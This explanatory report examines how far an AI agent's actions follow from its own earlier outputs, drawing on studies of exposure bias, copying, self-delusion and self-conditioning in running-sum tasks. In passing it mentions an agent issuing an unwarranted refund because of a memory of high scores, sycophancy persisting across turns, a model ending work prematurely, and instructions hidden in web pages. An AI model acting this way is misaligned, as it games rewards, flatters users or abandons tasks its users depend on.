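# How far an AI agent's actions follow from its own earlier outputs

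## What are the possible sources of an agent's next action?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a booking site. The model only takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, runs the commands the model writes and passes back the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

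During a run, an agent writes reasoning, claims about what it has found, plans, and commands. The harness normally feeds this text back to the model before the next step, along with the user's request and the tool results. A late action can therefore come from the request, a tool result, or something the model wrote many steps earlier. If the action is wrong, the fix depends on its source. An agent that buys the wrong ticket because a website showed a false price needs a different fix from one that misread a correct price and later relied on its own note.

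### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's message. The model responds either with a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file, or with a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each prompt normally begins with the previous one unchanged, so the text grows with every step. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

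Every query Codex sends to the model is self-contained, so anything from step 3 that the model uses at step 20 must be in that query or in a file or page the agent can open. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a paper on the decisions of such agents, formally models the agent as acting on its history of observations, without direct access to the state of the environment. For example, an agent that books flights sees only text about the fare, some of which it wrote itself.

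In this report, the transcript is the full text that the model reads before acting, which consists of instructions, observations and its own earlier outputs, in order. An observation is text that the environment returns, such as a tool result, a web page or a file. The model's own outputs are everything it wrote earlier in the run, including tool calls. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one run.

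*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the choice of an action as a random draw. Given the user's task and the trajectory so far, the agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the agent samples one. Sorting the transcript by where each piece came from turns this into

P(action | instruction, observations, own outputs)

The sources are the three items to the right of the bar. Training and sampling also shape the action, but neither is part of the transcript. Training fixed the model's weights, and therefore the function P, while sampling adds chance. Differences in training would explain why one model books a flight that another would refuse to book, but here the model stays the same and only the text it reads changes.

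The history a model reads can differ from what happened. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) formally describes a function that cuts or summarises the history before the model reads it, and a parser that extracts the executable command from the model's output. The rest of the output, such as the reasoning, has no effect on the outside world at that step.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a user tells an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon next week. At step 2, a search returns a Tuesday flight for $180 and a Wednesday flight for $210, with fine print showing that only the Wednesday fare is refundable. At step 3, the agent wrongly notes that the Tuesday fare is refundable. It spends the next sixteen steps on baggage rules, seat maps and passenger details, then books the Tuesday flight at step 20.

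"The note drove the booking" is a claim about a contrast: change the note, hold the instruction and the observations fixed, and the probability of the booking falls. Written out, with S for the agent's own outputs and S′ for whatever replaces them,

effect of own outputs = P(action | instruction, observations, S) − P(action | instruction, observations, S′)

The same subtraction works for the other two sources. The numbers below are invented, but an experimenter could collect real ones by running the model many times at step 20 on each edited transcript.

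| Source changed | Replacement | Probability of booking Tuesday | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.95 | |
| Own outputs | Note corrected: only Wednesday is refundable | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Own outputs | Note deleted | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Instruction | User asks only for the baggage allowance | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Instruction | The word "refundable" deleted | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Observations | Booking page shows Tuesday as sold out | 0.02 | 0.93 |
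| Observations | Fine print allows refunds on Tuesday | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The agent has no reason to book a flight without the request, and it can't book the Tuesday flight if no seat is available. Without the note, it has to go back to the search result and read the fine print again, which it sometimes misreads a second time. Deleting the word "refundable" from the request changes almost nothing, even though that is the condition the agent violated, because the false note makes the Tuesday flight look both cheapest and refundable, so either wording leads to the same booking.

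### Replaced with what?

The note has an effect of 0.92 in one row and 0.55 in another. Both figures are correct because each compares the note with a different replacement, and neither can be interpreted unless its replacement is stated. Philosophers who treat causation as contrastive include this comparison in their definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains that, on their view, a causal claim has the form "c, rather than c*, is a cause of e". For example, smoking a pack a day rather than nothing may be a cause of someone's lung cancer, but smoking a pack rather than two packs is not.

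Epidemiologists have met the same difficulty in practice. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discusses estimates of the deaths obesity causes and points out that the number of deaths averted depends on how people lose the weight. Changed eating habits, gene therapy and liposuction would each affect mortality differently. "Without obesity" is therefore an incomplete specification, as is "without the note".

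Replacing an agent's own text with a corrected version isolates the effect of an error, while replacing it with neutral text measures the effect of the content, whether true or false. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's replies before the last with "Acknowledged.", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final reply again. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, rejects deleting the text because this can leave a transcript unlike anything the model would meet in normal use. He prefers to sample the step again from the same model and see what follows.

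Mahale points out that redrawing has its own weakness. If the model writes the same thing every time, the redraw changes nothing, and the measured effect is zero even if the step was decisive. For example, if the model misreads the fine print nine times in ten, a redrawn note is usually the same false note. The booking probability then falls only from 0.95 to about 0.86, so the note's measured effect is about 0.09. Comparing the false note with the corrected one gave an effect ten times as large.

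Experimenters can edit observations in the same way. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps the recorded run identical up to that point, and lets the agent continue from there. Restarting a recorded run from an earlier step with something changed is called a replay. This one shows what would have happened if the search had missed that document.

### Why the shares need not add up to one

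The largest drops for the three sources in the table are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.93. They sum to 2.75, although the booking's probability was only 0.95, because the booking needed the request, the available seat and the note together, and removing any one of them eliminates nearly all of that probability. Levine reports the same pattern for disease, where the fractions attributed to risk factors one at a time usually sum to more than 100%, because lower cholesterol might also have prevented a heart attack that lower blood pressure would have prevented.

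The sum can also be far too small. Suppose that at step 9 the agent copied its false claim into a plan. Deleting only the note at step 3 leaves the plan, and deleting only the plan leaves the note, so the agent books Tuesday either way. Correcting both would have changed the booking. Philosophers call related cases preemption, in which a backup would produce the effect if the actual cause failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a terminally ill patient who dies of a morphine overdose but would otherwise have died of her disease.

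Redundancy of this kind is common enough to distort real measurements. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on 157 facts from long documents, first masking the one place annotators had marked as the answer's source, then masking every copy of the fact. In more than 22% of the cases where the model had originally answered correctly, it still answered correctly after the first mask and failed only after the second. Agent transcripts probably have the same problem, since agents restate their conclusions in plans and summaries.

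*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a simple check that works when there are only two inputs. It gives a model each input alone and compares the answer with the one the model gave with both. If each input alone reproduces the answer, either was enough; if neither does, the model needed both. No percentage split between the inputs describes both situations well. An attribution score, a single number for how much one part of the transcript contributed to an action, therefore relies on a convention for dividing such joint effects.

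### Two paths from an agent's text to its action

The note at step 3 influences step 20 because the model reads it in the transcript. This is the direct path. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced the pattern of alternating written thoughts with actions, explains that a thought does not affect the external environment and so brings back no observation. A thought can therefore influence later steps only through the transcript until an action carries its content into the environment.

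A tool call can also influence later actions indirectly, by changing the world that the agent later observes. Suppose that at step 5 the agent saves its notes, including the false claim, to a file named trip.txt, and at step 18 it opens the file. The claim is now labelled as a tool output, just like text from the airline's website, even though the agent wrote it. An experimenter who edits only the text labelled as the agent's own would find that the agent still makes the same booking after every edit, and might wrongly conclude that it was following the evidence.

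The indirect path is common for agents that write software. Bolin notes that such an agent's primary output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and the agent will read much of that code again. Long runs also depend on saved files. An engineer at Anthropic describes a system in which a planning agent expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification, and other agents then build and test the product, communicating through files. He told the planner to avoid fine technical detail because an error in the specification would cascade into everything built on it. The planner's text serves as an instruction to the building agent. It counts as the agent's own output only if one takes the agent to be the whole system rather than a single model.

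It can also be unclear whether a stored memory counts as the agent's own output or as outside information. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into user input, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, and treats retrieved memories as something the agent receives. In one of its illustrations, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent immediately issues a refund because of a memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. That memory records the agent's own past conduct, but it reaches the agent as outside information. Sorting such text by origin requires a log of who wrote it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and which session each memory came from.

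Text labelled as the agent's own output can also contain information from other sources. When a transcript nears the maximum length a model can take in, many harnesses shorten it by having the model summarise it, a step known as compaction. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, this summary became the input for later turns. The model then receives the user's request, the search results and the agent's notes in its own words, so editing its "own outputs" at that point edits all three sources.

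Measuring the indirect path requires going back to step 3, changing the note, and rerunning the agent and its tools from there, which is harder than editing text. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that irreversible operations and changing outside services call for snapshots of the environment, which a text log cannot supply. For example, rerunning the agent does not undo a ticket purchase, and the fare may have changed since the original run.

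Rerunning from step 3 also lets the agent's later decisions change. Mahale separates a step's direct effect, measured with all later steps held fixed, from its effect through later choices. A step can have almost no direct effect but a large overall effect. If the agent reads only its plan by step 20, the false note may have little direct effect there, yet it may have determined the action by shaping the plan at step 9. The two effects can also oppose each other. A note that makes Tuesday attractive might lead the agent to check the fare rules at step 12 and find a reason against Tuesday. Mahale shows that in such cases the share of the overall effect credited to later steps can exceed one.

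### When an agent should follow itself

Relying on its own earlier outputs can also help an agent. If it ignored its record of buying a ticket at step 20, it might buy a second one at step 21. A plan saves the agent from working out the whole task again at each step, and some information is recorded only in its own outputs. Anthropic describes its model Claude keeping a running tally in its notes while playing the video game *Pokémon*. The tally showed 1,234 steps of training so far and eight levels gained out of a target of ten. After the harness clears the transcript, the agent reads the notes and continues, without having to work out again what it was doing and why.

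The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful. If the Tuesday fare had been refundable, the note at step 3 would have been true and would have influenced the booking just as strongly, and the user would have had the right ticket. Self-dependence does harm when the earlier text is wrong or out of date and the agent follows it even though the instruction and the observations support a different action. Judging whether this has happened also requires comparing the action with what the user asked for.

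Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, offer a standard for judging whether an action is on task. An action passes if it serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably count as a contribution to the task. It need not be efficient, so checking the fare rules three times would pass. Buying the non-refundable ticket fails because of its consequences. Ning and colleagues also separate failures that an outsider induces, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a web page, from those that arise inside the agent through faulty reasoning. The flight booking is an internal failure, but that category also includes failures that have little to do with the agent trusting its own text.

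One possible source of an agent's next action is the length of its transcript. All models recall any given piece of a transcript less accurately as it gets longer, a decline Anthropic calls "context rot". An agent with a correct note at step 3 might still book Tuesday by mistake because sixteen steps of seat maps came after the note. Some models have also changed their behaviour near what they took to be the length limit. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work too early, a problem largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5.

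Removing an agent's text also shortens the transcript, so an effect of length can easily be mistaken for self-dependence. Li and colleagues controlled for length by repeating "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the short replacement raised average scores by 0.069 on a scale from zero to one and the full-length replacement raised them by 0.068, so the gain came from removing the model's text rather than from shortening the transcript. Studies of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, need a similar control because transcripts with more errors tend to be longer.

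In the other case that looks similar, the agent books Tuesday because the word "refundable" in its instructions no longer affects its choices, whatever its notes contain. Compaction can cause this by dropping the condition from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive summaries lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

Correcting the note helps separate the cases. If the agent then books Wednesday, it was still following the condition, and the false note had made the condition appear met. If it books Tuesday despite the accurate note, the cause is the length of the transcript or the instruction's loss of influence. Removing the seat maps and baggage rules while keeping the request intact tests for length. The diagnoses can overlap because a long transcript can weaken an instruction's influence.

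## Why would a model take its own earlier outputs as evidence?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. One line of a document is a good guide to the next because the same person usually wrote both. A contract that opens in careful legal English will continue that way, and an essay with two wrong dates in its first paragraph probably has more later on. The best prediction therefore continues the text in the same manner.

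An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all authors are careful and get 5% of their statements wrong, while the other half are careless and get 40% wrong. Before reading anything, a predictor should expect the next statement to be wrong 22.5% of the time. After one wrong statement, the probability that the author is careless is 0.89, and the chance that the next statement is wrong rises to 36%. After one correct statement, that chance falls to 19% instead. These predictions are right for a stranger's document. But if the predictor is writing the document itself, its own error raises the chance of another in the same way, even though its knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

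### Trained on one kind of text, run on another

During this training, the model always reads a beginning that a person wrote, but in use it reads its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch "exposure bias". Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how an early mistake goes back in as input, which puts the model in a situation it never met in training and leads to more mistakes. Both teams worked with small networks that wrote captions or translated sentences, long before anyone built agents on language models. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) still uses the same definition of exposure bias.

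Bengio and colleagues' remedy was to choose at random, for each word during training, whether to feed the model the true previous word or its own guess, with guesses becoming more common as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own guesses from the start cut the score to 11.2, because it never learned the task. Ranzato and colleagues objected that the method keeps the same target whatever the model has written. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again.

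They had the model write whole sentences instead, scored them, and used reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to high scores more likely. Training an agent on its own runs follows the same principle. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains that this avoids the mismatch, because the model practises on the kind of transcript it will meet in use, but that the feedback is sparse. A score at the end of a long run doesn't identify which step went wrong.

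How much exposure bias matters for text is less clear. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that accumulated errors do little harm to text models, although they considerably harmed the paper's own audio model. Agents may be more vulnerable than other text models because their runs are long. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two "student" models that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared their transcripts with Claude's turn by turn. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. The transcripts contain tool results as well as the student's own text, so the measurement doesn't separate the effects of the two.

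Lauffer and colleagues let a student model start each task, handed over to an expert model at a random turn, and trained the student on the expert's part. Before this training, their larger student solved 31.2% of a set of real software problems. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, and training on a slightly smaller mixture of complete expert runs and handed-over runs raised it to 40.0%. When they also trained the student to reproduce its own part of the handed-over runs, it scored 31.8%, losing almost the whole gain. Training it on runs that were entirely its own, even successful ones, severely lowered its performance. Unlike this kind of imitation, reinforcement learning can also make a choice less likely after a failure.

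Exposure bias explains why a model might become unreliable after its own mistake, but not how its behavior would change. An unfamiliar transcript could just as well make an agent act erratically as make it stick to what it wrote before.

### Copying

Attention heads are components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head, which completes patterns by copying. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely.

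*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) works through the sequence A B C A B. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with information about the token before it, so C is marked as following B. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head in a later layer attends to the token marked as following B, which is C, and raises the probability that C comes next. Larger models use more complicated versions, but the principle is the same.

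This matching doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tests for it with random sequences, scoring each head by how much of its attention goes to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or higher, and a few scored up to 0.98. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which removing heads one after another reduced a model's copying ability almost linearly from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying, not just the high-scoring ones.

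This ability is worth keeping. A user who gives three product descriptions in a certain format and asks for a fourth expects the model to follow the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and disabling induction heads in small models impairs it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats runaway repetition as the same process taken too far, with induction heads overriding the rest of the model. It also describes a kind of repetition that needs no pattern in the prompt, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. *LoopGuard* (2026) points out that a loop can sustain itself once it has begun. With induction heads, this happens because every repetition adds another match for the next one.

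Other researchers attribute the behavior to the training text, which is itself full of repetition. The two explanations are compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites a finding that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form.

The matching does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. An agent that issues the same failing command three times creates the same kind of pattern in its transcript as the user did with three product descriptions. Chat formats label each author's text, so a model could learn to discount its own. Experiments on agents are needed to determine how often copying causes repeated failures.

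Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, isolated the effect in a game with ten buttons that give different rewards. They generated a history of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models to choose next. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly preferred the most rewarding button tried so far. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning and choices halved its copying, from 70% to 35%, when the press had been repeated only a few times, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions. Because a random program had made all the presses, the small model was responding to how often an action appeared in its transcript, and loyalty to its own decisions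 can't explain the copying.

### Actions that reveal what the actor knows

Crude copying might disappear in larger or better-trained models. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) identifies a different problem, called self-delusion, that would remain even if a model predicted its training data perfectly.

Imagine a panel with two buttons, L and R, one of which is right. The odds are even. An expert knows which one it is and presses it 90% of the time, slipping on the other 10%. A model learns from recordings of many such experts, and the recordings contain the presses but no mention of what the expert knew. From these the model can learn that a press reveals the hidden fact. When an expert presses L,

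P(L is right | expert presses L) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

This is a correct inference about experts. Now the model operates the panel itself. It has no information about which button is right, so its prediction of what an expert would do is split evenly, and it draws L at random. The press goes into the transcript, where it looks like any expert's press. If the model applies the rule it learned, its probability that L is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It will then press L again with probability 0.82, and if it does, the probability that L is right rises to about 0.988, even though the model has received no information about the buttons.

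| Presses so far | Probability that L is right, if presses count as evidence | Chance of pressing L next | Probability that L is right, if presses count as the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| L, L | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| L, L, L | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

The middle columns show conditioning, which treats the press as something the world produced and shifts belief towards whichever possibility made it likelier. The last column treats the press as an intervention, written do(press L). The model's own random draw chose the button, and L was equally likely to come up whichever button was right, so the press carries no information and the probability stays at 0.5. The results of an intervention can still be informative. If a light comes on after the press, the model should condition on that observation. Ortega and colleagues' rule is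 to learn from the effects of one's actions and never from the actions themselves.

Without feedback, a model that conditions on its own earlier presses behaves exactly like an expert, pressing one button steadily with an occasional slip. In half of its runs the button is wrong, and the transcripts of those runs look as consistent as the rest.

Feedback helps only if it is informative enough. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five buttons, where the expert chose the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best button gave a reward on 75% of presses and the others on 25%. In one run, the model that conditioned on its own actions never pressed the best button. It pressed one wrong button 19 times and another once, and only 5 of the 20 presses gave a reward. The failures did not correct the model because each press multiplied the odds in favour of the pressed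 button over any other button by six (0.6/0.1), while a failure divided those odds by only three. Each failed press therefore doubled the odds. In the three runs where the model treated its presses as interventions, it found the best button every time.

The argument fails if the experts acted only on information that is also in the transcript. Their actions then reveal nothing further, and a model can condition on its own actions without harm. The argument also fails when observations reveal the hidden fact. If pressing the wrong button always sounds an alarm, one press is enough to find the right one.

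The false note about the refundable Tuesday fare is thus a poor example of self-delusion, because the transcript also contains the fine print that contradicts it. A better example is an agent that names the cause of a crash without having opened the log. People who name a cause have usually checked the log, so the statement is good evidence when a person wrote it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then appears in its transcript as a statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may rely on it in what it writes next.

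Some of what an agent writes is informative, though, and shouldn't be treated as an uninformative intervention. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a model reasoning without tools has only its own intermediate steps to go on. If it has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408, it should use that result. It calculated 408 from the question, whereas it drew "Maxwell" at random. The model may state both with equal confidence, so it needs some way to tell which of its statements it derived and which it guessed.

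### The padlock experiment

More data of the same kind can't fix self-delusion, since the model has already learned that data correctly. Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert watch the model act and show what the expert would have done at each point. That requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training. Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining the model on its own actions and their real results is enough. In the two-button game, a press of L is right 90% of the time in recordings of experts. In recordings of the guessing model, it would be right 50% of the time, which is the correct figure for the model.

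One experiment used a padlock made of 15 switches. A player flips one switch per turn until the positions match a secret code. Ten positions in the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The experts in the training games knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips, so when an expert flipped one of the last five switches, it had been in the wrong position. A player who doesn't know the code has to try up to 32 combinations of those five switches.

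Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on the experts' games, let it play, and compared its predicted probability that the lock would now open with the true probability. They measured delusion as a divergence between the two, which is zero when they agree. The divergence was 1.3863, about the same as being certain that the lock will open when the true chance is one in four. The team then continued training the model on games it had played, with those that missed the code labelled as failures, and the divergence fell to 0.1773.

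This training hardly changed the model's play. The model found the code in 16.3% of games before it and 17.1% afterwards. But it got better at estimating whether its actions had worked. That would still be useful in an agent, since an agent that doubts its guess has a reason to check it. The experts' games were useful too, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

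Douglas and colleagues also describe a version of the problem where the hidden fact is the player's skill. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners began with a heart, because few of those who began with a diamond went on to pick two more. A model that has learned from these players favours the heart when asked for a winner's first move. As in the careless author example, it predicts its own later moves from the average skill of the people it learned from.

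All these models were tiny, and none wrote language. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training a predictor to be an assistant works partly by removing such delusions, but they did not test this. Thinking models, which learn to reason at length before answering, are an obvious place to look for an improvement.

### Persistence in real conversations

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for this kind of persistence in full-size language models. They ran 20-turn conversations with three models whose weights are public and recorded at each turn whether the model showed a given behaviour: a wrong answer to a factual question, a refusal, or sycophancy (fitting the answer to the user's apparent opinion). They ordered the questions so that neighbouring ones were on similar topics.

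Their measure adds two probabilities: that the behaviour recurs after a turn in which it occurred, and that it stays absent after a turn in which it didn't. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. Across six sets of questions, the sum averaged 1.31. Refusal persisted most, at nearly 1.6, and wrong answers least, at about 1.13. On one set of factual questions, the models answered wrongly 74% of the time after a wrong answer and about 62% of the time after a right one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four sets the team could use with them.

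The obvious alternative explanation is that the model responds similarly to similar questions. Two neighbouring questions about an obscure television series are both hard, and two neighbouring requests for help with a crime are both likely to be refused. A model with no memory of the previous turn would therefore also score above 1 on such a sequence. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average fell to 1.06, and for wrong answers it was practically 1. They conclude that a change of topic stops earlier outputs from influencing later ones. But the average would also fall if the original effect had come mostly from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

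Simhi and colleagues ran a better test on one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared its responses to the same question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The sums then ranged from 1.03 to 1.20, with an average of 1.10, and were only about 1.03 for wrong answers. They take this as confirmation that the previous state matters, and the result does support that. It also suggests that much of the original 1.31 came from the questions, although one model's figures need not match the average of three. The test still doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own text, because the preceding question varied along with the model's reply. Editing the reply while keeping that question the same would isolate it.

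The study also measured the models' internal states. As a model begins an answer, its activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Simhi and colleagues averaged the arrows for turns with a behaviour and for turns without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Behaviours with wider angles also persisted more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 over the 18 combinations of model and question set. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its state turned only about three-quarters of the way on average. The team interprets this as a "geometric trap", in which the model has to cross a wide gap to change its behaviour and tends to stop short.

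In the shuffled conversations, the angles were about as wide as before but the persistence almost disappeared, which is evidence that the gap alone is not enough to cause it. A wide angle may only mean that the model represents refusing and complying very differently, which would be true whether or not one refusal leads to the next. The incomplete turns don't require a causal link either, because when a model changes its behaviour between two similar questions, the case is probably borderline. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not establish a cause.

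## Do an agent's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely?

In the conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied, one wrong answer barely raised the chance of another when they compared responses to the same question. Those questions were separate from each other, whereas an agent's steps build on earlier ones. The simplest baseline for such a task assumes that steps fail independently. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to get the task length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

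H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a step accuracy of 99%, an agent has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9%, it has the same odds on a 693-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, so gains that look tiny on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one.

Self-conditioning is the claim that p falls once the transcript contains the model's own errors. It can't affect H, because the formula covers only the steps up to the first error, and before then the transcript contains none of the model's own errors. If an agent makes its first mistake sooner than the formula predicts, the cause must be something else, such as the length of the transcript. Self-conditioning matters after the first error, in tasks where the agent could still recover or where every further error does more damage.

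The effect's importance also depends on its strength. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps when it has made no earlier mistakes, and that its error rate rises by k times the share of its earlier steps that were wrong. In the long run, its error rate settles at 1% / (1 − k), which is 2% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the error rate keeps rising until nearly every step is wrong. An experiment that only detects the effect therefore can't establish whether it is minor or severe.

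### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

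The team tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn, which is easier than the rest because it only requires adding a number to zero. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The formula gives about the same result for a constant accuracy of 95%. In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, but their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total, even with no lookups.

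To study what happens after the first mistake, the team also scored each turn on its own, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This excludes errors that the model carries forward. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on, which could be due to the growing transcript or to the errors in it.

The team separated the effects of length and errors with planted histories, in which the experimenters write the earlier assistant turns and show them to the model as its own. They chose what share of the earlier answers would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, the model has no errors to follow, so any decline since the first turn is due to length. The histories with errors have the same length and format, so any additional decline is due to the errors. The design assumes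 that a model treats planted answers as it would its own.

Even after an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the team planted more errors. Sinha and colleagues conclude that self-conditioning increases with model size. Part of the increase may only reflect that larger models start from a higher accuracy, which leaves more room for a drop.

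Their explanation matches the example of the careless author, and they add that larger models are better at this kind of prediction.

### Why thinking models did better

When the team switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, planted errors no longer lowered accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and may weaken their tendency to continue the text. Alternatively, the chat format may protect the model by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns, so that it reasons afresh each turn. In the reasoning that the team inspected, the model never referred back to earlier answers.

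The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The team also prompted ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, and they still self-conditioned. But these models hadn't had the special training, and the team left their earlier reasoning in the transcript because they stopped reasoning without it. Either difference could explain why they did worse than the thinking models.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the training. The researchers planted three wrong answers to a question before asking it again. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, then averaged 42.6% on three tests of social reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers raised this to 46.3%, and reinforcement learning on prompts that contained planted mistakes raised it to 62.7%. On three tests of logical reasoning, the averages were 40.2%, 39.5% and 42.8%, in the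 same order. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to protect this model, but this may not hold for most thinking models, which are much larger and trained far more extensively.

The running sum also makes it unusually easy for a model to ignore its earlier answers. The user's messages still contain every word, so a model that can add a hundred numbers in a single turn doesn't need its previous total. Thinking models can do this. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Models that answered without reasoning failed beyond about six words.

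An agent often can't disregard its earlier outputs, because it needs them to continue. If its own summary is the only record of a two-hour search, the agent has to trust the summary or repeat the search. The Qwen3 result shows that thinking models can disregard wrong answers they don't need, but it doesn't show how they handle wrong answers they depend on.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Asking models to check the previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checks soon filled the space available for the transcript, and the thinking models hardly benefited. Showing a model only its most recent turns weakened the effect, but this remedy is limited to tasks that don't require the older turns.

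### Tests on newer models

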